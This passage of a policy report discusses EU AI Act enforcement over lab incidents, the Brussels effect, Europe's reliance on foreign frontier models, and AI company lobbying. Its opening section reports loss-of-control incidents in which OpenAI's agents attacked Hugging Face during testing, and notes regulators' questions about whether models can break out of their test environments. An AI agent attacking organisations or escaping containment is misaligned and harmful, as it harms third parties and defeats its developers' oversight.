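On October 9, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Panel held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

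Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a later set written for the two companies.

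Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris, so it may not be clear whether it counts.

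Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The requests have already given the AI Office a legal right to information that the companies had not volunteered. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the requests have led either company to change how it tests models.

### The dispute over research

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission has a case rely mainly on this exemption.

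Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it also covers what happens before release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the compute threshold, often before they finish training it. This requirement would be odd if the Act applied only after release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

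The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this exclusion may not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, even though the target was a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Much depends on whether the models were already on sale in Europe:

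- If a model was already on the EU market, the company would struggle to rely on an exemption for work done before release.
- If a model went on sale later, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the dangers of developing it, even if the test itself was exempt.
- If a company never offered the model in Europe, the Commission's case would be much weaker.

A model that a company keeps for itself could still be dangerous, particularly if the company uses it to build more capable models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) addresses part of this problem. It explains that building a model into the company's own AI system can sometimes count as putting the model on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The guidance would help less if the company kept all its work on American servers than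 if it used the system in Europe.

Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The notification doesn't settle whether the Act applies, since a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to. The Commission's guidelines don't settle it either, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. If the court accepted a broad research exemption, European law would cover the sale of frontier models much better than their development.

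### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, that contain high-risk AI have until August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission. The law also reduced paperwork for smaller companies and, from December 2, 2026, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

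The Omnibus did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models or change the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It is therefore evidence that the EU has eased its regulation of everyday uses of AI, but not of frontier models.

But it did give the AI Office more work. The office now supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. So the people investigating OpenAI's models may also have to handle complaints that ChatGPT doesn't tell users they are talking to an AI.

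### The AI Office's staff and expertise

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to figures from Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

That is a small team for the work. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. If all 40 members of the safety unit did nothing else, they could staff teams of that size at only six companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain supports strong AI regulation, so its estimate may be high, but even half that number would be twice the current safety unit.

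A regulator doesn't need as many experts as the companies it regulates, because it can make them do much of the work. The AI Office can require a provider to run tests and explain the results, then focus on doubtful claims. It still needs people who can tell when an impressive safety report has left something out. METR found such an omission at Anthropic only after examining private evidence.

Outside experts provide some of this knowledge. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members of the Scientific Panel in June. They serve two-year terms, and most work at universities. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who studies how to verify that AI systems are safe, as its lead scientific adviser. Most panel members have other jobs and cannot replace full-time investigators.

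Employees of AI companies can also report suspected violations confidentially through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which could help the office find problems that companies leave out of their documents. EU law protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, though an employee in San Francisco might struggle to use that protection against an American employer.

The AI Office can hire independent evaluators to test models, but many of the best candidates have worked with the companies that develop them. Under the July procedural rules, the Commission must consider any contracts an evaluator has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both began new work inside frontier developers in the autumn of 2026. The rules don't automatically exclude either organization, but OpenAI or Anthropic could object to their appointment,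 and so could critics who think the evaluators are too close to the companies.

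## Whether European rules shape AI beyond Europe

The European Commission presents the AI Act as the first comprehensive AI law and as a way for Europe to lead the world in governing AI. Europe can lead in this sense only if companies choose to apply EU rules to customers outside Europe or other governments choose to copy EU laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the Brussels effect in 2012.

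The Brussels effect begins when a company follows European rules where they don't bind it, as when an American developer that must follow the EU AI Act for its customers in Germany also follows it for customers in Texas. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) connects the term with the Act's reach over foreign companies, but that reach is only ordinary law.

### Bradford's conditions and the 2022 prediction

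Bradford argues that companies will apply a jurisdiction's rules worldwide if five conditions hold:

1. Its market is too large to abandon.
2. Its regulators have the skill and power to write rules and enforce them.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules protect people who cannot easily move, such as consumers, so a company can't escape by relocating.
5. Making a separate version for that market costs more than selling one version everywhere.

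*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) restates these conditions as two decisions a company makes. It first decides whether the European market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for other markets.

Suppose a rule makes a product slightly worse, costing a company 1% of its sales wherever it applies the rule. If a company with Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion earned 15% of it in Europe, extending the rule to the rest of the world would cost about $580 million a year. The company would extend it only if keeping a separate European version cost more. A filter that checks a user's location would cost far less, but training a second frontier model could easily cost more.

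Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that companies would apply parts of the EU's AI Act worldwide and that some governments would copy it. They were most confident about "high-risk" uses of AI, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought the effect might extend to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, if complying required fundamental changes to those models. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for such models. Their main prediction is still untested because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

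### How well frontier models fit the conditions

The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and companies have been reluctant to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the threat within days.

A shortage of compute weakens Europe's position, however. A developer with more demand than it can serve could leave Europe and sell the freed capacity elsewhere. If it earned 15% of its revenue in Europe but could resell 80% of that capacity, leaving would reduce its revenue by only 3%. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that is about $2 billion a year, compared with $10 billion if none of the capacity could be resold. Europe's bargaining power should recover if the shortage ends.

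The EU has written detailed rules for frontier models but has not yet shown that it can enforce them against a developer. Its rules are stricter than California's, but much of the code of practice builds on safety frameworks and tests that leading companies had already adopted. The rules do not change a company's behavior where they require what it already does everywhere.

European consumers can't easily move, so Bradford's fourth condition holds for the sale of AI. It holds much less well for development, because a company can train and test a model in the United States. The Act's research exemption may also cover that work.

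Whether a company can split its product by region depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Change how the model is trained | Only by training a second model |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Not really, but it can release the model elsewhere before the tests are finished |
| Publish a summary of the training data | No, because anyone can read it |
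| Send documents to the AI Office | Yes |
| Add labels, filters or privacy choices | Yes, by checking the user's location |

The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules that change the model itself, and weakest for rules about the service around it.

### What companies have changed outside Europe

The best evidence that companies voluntarily follow the AI Act comes from their public statements. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their AI governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. This shows that companies outside the law's reach pay attention to it. But the figure leaves out every company that ignores the Act, and a company can cite a law without changing its products.

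*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found much less influence. Developers around the world still used terms from the GDPR in their privacy policies, but only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. The study appeared only three months after the Act's duties for model developers began, and privacy policies are an unlikely place to find changes in safety testing. The study is therefore better evidence that the GDPR still has influence than that the AI Act has failed.

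It can be hard to tell why a company changed its product worldwide. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Four weeks later, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which also kept those chats out of its training data, and the service returned to Italy within days. OpenAI said it had been working on the feature for months and had not introduced it because of the ban, though the ban may have hastened its release. OpenAI did respond to the ban by adding a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, but it offered the form only to Europeans.

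There is even less evidence that European rules have changed frontier safety practices beyond Europe. A developer that tests a model to satisfy the EU's code of practice also tests the model that Americans use, but most signatories already ran such tests, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks too. To attribute a change to the code, researchers would need to find a test or safeguard that a company added after the code was published, that no other law required, and that the company would not have added anyway. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their test environments could lead to such a change in the United States, where both companies do much of their testing.

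### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies have often responded to European rules by delaying a product in Europe instead of changing it everywhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard protected privacy. Google added privacy controls and explanations before the European launch.

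In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some of their technology to rivals. Apple argued that complying could weaken its users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as an admission that the features would restrict competition. European iPhone users received the features in the spring of 2025, about five months after Americans did.

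After the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It called European regulation unpredictable. Its licence for those models excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta could not physically keep the weights out of Europe, because they were on the open internet, but the licence let it separate the EU from the rest of its market.

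These disputes concerned data protection and competition law, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act's rules for models. They do show that European regulators can win changes to a product sold in Europe while the American version stays the same. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation for a delay, because doing so puts pressure on lawmakers, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the product was otherwise ready.

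Some delays in European access to AI models are not caused by European rules. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 because of its hacking abilities. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

### Which governments have copied the AI Act

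Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways an EU law can spread to other governments. A government may admire the law and copy it, or adopt it through an international body that the EU has influenced. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals face the same costs. The EU can also make access to its market depend on other countries having similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung expected copying to matter most for AI, especially in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU.

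| | Status | Resemblance to the AI Act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" uses and for models above a compute threshold | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Brazil | A bill passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the lower house | Banned and high-risk uses | 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation |
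| Japan | In force since 2025 | Little; mainly promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate | None |

Of the laws in force outside the EU, South Korea's is the closest to the AI Act. It makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative, as the EU does. But it has few outright bans, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about 100,000 times South Korea's. South Korea set its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's and the same as California's. President Biden used that number in an executive order in October 2023, before the EU agreed on the final text of its Act, so the Korean law may owe as much to US policy as to the EU's.

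Brazil's bill borrows more of the European structure, with risk tiers and penalties based on turnover. Japan chose a lighter approach, and its AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice but not impose fines. Canada had proposed binding rules for "high-impact" systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to be more open to European influence than the US federal government. But China has mostly regulated AI before the EU. It had binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for public generative AI services in 2023, before the AI Act became law.

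Siegmann and Anderljung warn that when another government passes a similar law, it is hard to tell whether it copied the EU or responded independently to the same problem. Their 2022 prediction looks partly right so far. Several governments have taken up the idea of regulating AI by risk, but few have adopted penalties large enough to concern a frontier developer.

### The African Union and ASEAN

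The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It encourages members to write national strategies, train people and protect rights, but it places no legal duties on companies. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and added advice on generative AI a year later. EU officials had lobbied Asian governments for stricter rules. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, has since passed an AI law that sorts systems by risk.

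ASEAN's members have more inhabitants than the EU, and Africa has about three times as many, but both regions have much less purchasing power, and their regional bodies can't make a single law that applies in all their member states. An EU regulation applies in all 27 member states at once, including those whose governments voted against it. People can rely on the AI Act directly in national courts, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* explains, and the Commission can take a government that ignores EU law to the Court of Justice.

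The African Union can draft binding treaties, but each applies only to countries that ratify it. Its 2014 convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. ASEAN works by consensus, so one government can block a strict rule. A developer that dislikes one small country's law can leave that country, but avoiding a common law would mean giving up customers across the whole region.

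Copying the EU's text would not solve this problem. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) summarises critics' concerns that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce the law. A country with few AI specialists in its civil service could copy the AI Act's duties into law and still be unable to question a developer's safety report. It might gain more from demanding the reports that developers already send to EU regulators.

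### Europe's dependence on American models and chips

The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China, according to the Czech account *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026). European model developers earn less than 2% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has limited leverage in the AI supply chain.

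The EU can regulate technology companies it depends on, and has fined American ones for years without having a rival to Google. But banning a frontier model hurts Europeans more when they have no equally good substitute, which makes the threat of a ban less credible. Europe also has little control over its supply of frontier models. In June 2026, European companies and public bodies lost access to two of the best models overnight because of a US order against Anthropic that was not aimed at Europe.

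The US government has used this dependence to threaten other governments. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named Mistral, SAP, Spotify and other European companies as possible targets if the EU kept restricting American companies. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

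*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) gives the economic argument behind such pressure. American companies supply most of the models and AI systems used in Europe, so they bear most of the Act's cost. Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that this could deter investment and help China catch up. Yet the Act applies equally to Chinese developers that sell in Europe, and the leading American companies can easily afford its paperwork.

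The effect of the threats is hard to judge. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and X a smaller sum in December, and it began enforcing the rules for AI models on schedule. It postponed the high-risk rules while under American pressure, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards needed for compliance were late. The decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test, because they would penalise two of the most important American AI companies under the Act itself.

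### Securing access to foreign models

On September 14, 2026, a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Its senior council includes the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Vestager. The strategy argues that if AI transforms the economy and world politics within a few years, Europe would need guaranteed access to frontier AI, either from foreign developers or by building its own. The strategy focuses on foreign access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

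Nič reports that the group estimates that expense at about €800 billion over the first three years and considers a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option. European countries have since agreed to set up a joint frontier lab with a little over €1 billion to start, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. At the rate of spending the group thinks necessary, that money would last less than a day and a half. On that budget, the lab could still do useful research, but it could not catch up with OpenAI.

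The group instead proposes trading compute for access. American and Chinese companies urgently need places to build data centres, and parts of Europe have cheap electricity or old industrial sites with large grid connections. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the developer would promise Europeans the same access to its models as customers in its home country, including early access to restricted models such as Mythos. If the developer broke its promise, it could lose its favourable power supply or, in an extreme case, its chips.

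The bargain gives Europe leverage beyond its buying power, but it has two weaknesses. A contract with Anthropic would not override an American export order, so the company might have to break its promise. European countries would also compete for the same data centres, and a developer could choose the country that asked for the least, so they would need to agree on common terms first.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the group also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI data-centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Europe's capacity would have to triple if the world total stayed the same, and grow sixfold if the world total doubled.

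Stanciuc adds that the group wants willing countries to use Europe's chokepoints in the supply chain, above all ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Cutting off those machines would be a powerful threat, but it would work slowly and hurt Europe too. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they have for some time, and Europe buys the chips they make. ASML also depends on American parts, so Washington could retaliate. The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on export licences.

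### The case for building first

A month later, 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders published an open letter, The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026). They argue that Europe can't be satisfied with "simply regulating the technologies invented by others". They want simpler digital rules, one set of company rules for the whole EU, more private capital for growing companies, and a large allocation for AI in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. They also want public bodies to spend their technology budgets on European AI. In November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI similarly called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

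The signatories are persuasive about money and fragmentation. Europe has 35 national language models and none is competitive, according to an interview with Piotr Sankowski, one of the signatories (Kostanic, 2026). Dividing researchers and chips among national projects would leave each too small to compete even if Europe had no AI law.

The signatories' case is weaker as an argument against regulating frontier models. The AI Act's strictest model rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which few European companies can afford, so repealing those rules would mostly relieve American and Chinese developers. Most of the obstacles the letter lists, such as national company law and a shortage of investment, are not caused by the Act. The signatories also accept that Europe must protect safety and fundamental rights.

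Other critics doubt that Europe should try to build frontier models at all. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe has most to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the world's best models. ICLE's *Build AI, Don’t Block Access* warns that rules meant to favour European cloud companies could cut users off from the best models as the gap between them and the alternatives widens. A hospital required to use a weaker European model for the sake of sovereignty would be worse off immediately, while any benefit to European developers would come years later.

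Depending on foreign models also creates a conflict of interest for regulators. A government that has negotiated favoured access to a developer's models, and has the developer's data centre on its grid, will be reluctant to support banning them. It would help to separate the Commission's decisions on AI Act cases from the negotiations over access, but the Commission also represents the EU in trade talks with Washington.

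## How AI companies influence the rules that bind them

AI companies can influence a regulator long before it has to decide whether to restrict their models. Some of this influence is useful, because officials can't write sensible rules without talking to the people who build the technology. Influence becomes regulatory capture when it makes regulation serve the industry at the public's expense.

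*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried that regulatory capture would prevent regulation, weaken it, or make it overemphasize some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. These counts don't measure how often each method works.

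To show that a company influenced a rule, a researcher needs evidence that officials would otherwise have written a different one. A company may get the rule it wanted because officials already agreed with it.

| Channel | What the company provides | What it can gain | What would show influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Information, arguments, draft wording | Access and changes to a text | Officials adopt wording from a company's submission |
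| Campaign money | Advertising for or against candidates | Friendly lawmakers, and caution among the others | Lawmakers change position after a group spends money |
| Expertise | Test methods, research funding | A say in what counts as dangerous | A regulator picks a company's test over a better one |
| Staff moves | Jobs for officials, experts for government | Contacts and inside knowledge | Officials treat a future employer more gently than its rivals |
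| Standards | Engineers to sit on committees | Rules that match its existing practice | A committee drops a requirement after company members object |
| Threats to leave | Jobs and products it could withdraw | Delays and exemptions | Internal records give the threat as a reason |

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the Washington watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites Financial Times figures showing that in the first half of the year Anthropic nearly tripled its spending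 to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million.

Lobbying costs such companies little relative to their revenue. Anthropic took in about $16 billion in those six months and spent about two cents on federal lobbying for every $100 of revenue. Lobbying reports leave out most advertising and grants to think tanks, which also influence policy.

Higher lobbying spending doesn't reliably lead to new laws. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side had little advantage, partly because existing policy usually survived. This favours AI companies that want no new laws, since they only have to help stall bills. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm.

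The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated these totals from the EU's transparency register. A later count, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), gives €73 million, but it covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Companies declare their own budgets, and the campaign groups suspect that some understate them.

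In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the European Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three every working day. AI was the most lobbied topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The Financial Times later matched the lobbying register against officials' published meetings since the 2024 European election. It counted 302 meetings for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any European company had (Andersen, *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, 2026). These totals cover all subjects, not only AI.

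Companies also get far more access than their critics. LobbyControl reports that companies and business associations had 69% of the meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025, while non-governmental organisations had 16%. The Commission held five workshops while drafting the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

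The timing of the Omnibus also suggests influence. In October 2025 the Commission said it was not considering a pause in the AI Act (Kroet (2025), *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). A month later it proposed to delay the high-risk rules, though American pressure and the late technical standards could also explain the change. Mistral, ASML, SAP and four other European companies have since formed a group to press for faster cuts (Stan (2026), *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen*). Meta complained that the Omnibus "falls significantly short", and the law left the duties for frontier models in place.

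Meeting records can show that companies had access to legislators, but proving capture would take drafts and internal messages that show why officials changed the text. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) compared legislators' meetings with companies' lobbying positions on an EU law about sustainability, not AI. It found that large companies had disproportionate access and describes this as a risk of capture.

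### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money went to races before November (*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, Sataua, 2026).

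Two donor-funded networks oppose each other over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and relies heavily on Anthropic, which has given it $40 million (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*), 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

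The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, though Earle puts the total from groups linked to Anthropic at $10 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. Still, other state lawmakers may now hesitate before sponsoring a similar bill.

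In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most, $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress, and opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The super PACs' win rates overstate their success. *Election results* (White) combines figures for AI and cryptocurrency groups and covers the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side. A group can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are already safe. In competitive general elections, most of the money went to the losing side (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

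Campaign money can buy access. For a field experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, randomly describing the attendees either as donors or simply as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment involved ordinary donors and did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

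### Expertise, standards and jobs

Regulators need to know how to test frontier models, and the companies that build them know the most about this. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, a government centre would develop its testing methods with the developers it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party". It notes that normal American rulemaking limits this danger by requiring public consultation and reasons for each change. The government could also run the tests itself, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

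Companies' expertise can also let them set the agenda. The blueprint defines safety as preventing catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this definition defensible because catastrophes would do the most damage. It also considers the definition convenient for OpenAI, because everyday harms impose continuing costs on a company that sells products.

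Companies also fund outside experts. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinationals, objects to technology companies funding research on EU laws while legislators are still debating them. SOMO accepts that the researchers may believe their conclusions, but argues that companies choose to fund people who are likely to agree with them. It names the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published Nagrath's case against the AI Act, as part of this system. The funding doesn't make Nagrath's argument wrong, but it may explain why officials hear such arguments so often.

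Companies can also influence the rules through European technical standards. A company that follows an official standard under the AI Act is generally presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that, of the 143 members it identified on the committee writing these standards, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Committee work takes years and is mostly unpaid, so companies that can spare engineers have an advantage even if nobody excludes their critics.

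Staff moves also spread knowledge in both directions. Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned. American law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but they can still advise an employer behind the scenes. To show that such a job had bought influence, a researcher would need evidence that the official favoured the company while in office, or that former colleagues did so later.

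### Threats to leave

In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was headquartered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later but gave a different reason, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but the veto doesn't establish that its warning influenced Newsom.

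Singh and Reuel argue that such threats carry more weight where the economy depends on technology companies. Their example is Singapore, where the technology sector produced 17.7% of output in 2024.

### What companies asked for in the AI Act

The best evidence of successful lobbying on the AI Act comes from documents that Time obtained from the Commission. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a paper that OpenAI sent to officials in 2022, in which it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. Parliament dropped the amendment and wrote separate, lighter duties for general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result, so the change can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

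In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the draft EU AI Act's binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. The French company Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, an adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022. The proposal largely failed. The final Act kept the binding duties but exempted open-source developers such as Mistral from some of them.

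### How the code of practice changed

The EU AI Act left the details to a code of practice, so companies turned their lobbying to the code. The drafters took comments from almost 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. They published the first draft in November 2024 and the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

| Issue | First draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final version |
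|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | A named systemic risk | A risk companies may consider | Not a named risk, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts take part | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Copyright in datasets from other companies | Companies check before signing a contract | Companies make reasonable efforts to learn how others collected web data | No specific measure |

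Meta called the draft requirements unworkable, and CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, objected that the copyright duties and outside evaluations went beyond the Act. Civil society groups and several legislators who had negotiated the Act protested when the third draft made it optional for companies to assess the risk of discrimination. Authors' and publishers' groups wanted stronger copyright duties and condemned the final text.

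Developers had better access than most other participants to the people drafting the code. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the drafters held separate workshops with developers, while most others had to comment in writing or in large online meetings. The drafters had a practical reason to consult the companies that would have to follow the code, and the same reason to consult the people it was meant to protect.

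The copyright change is the one most likely to have resulted from lobbying, since the drafters twice weakened the duty in the direction companies wanted, but the public record doesn't show whose comment persuaded them. The discrimination change is less clear, because even a simple hiring program can discriminate, which gave the drafters a legal reason not to list discrimination among the risks specific to the most advanced models. They partly reversed that change after the protests. The drafters kept outside evaluation despite the industry's objections. The AI Office could resolve much of the doubt by publishing each submission beside the changes that followed it.

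### Whether companies want rules that shut out rivals

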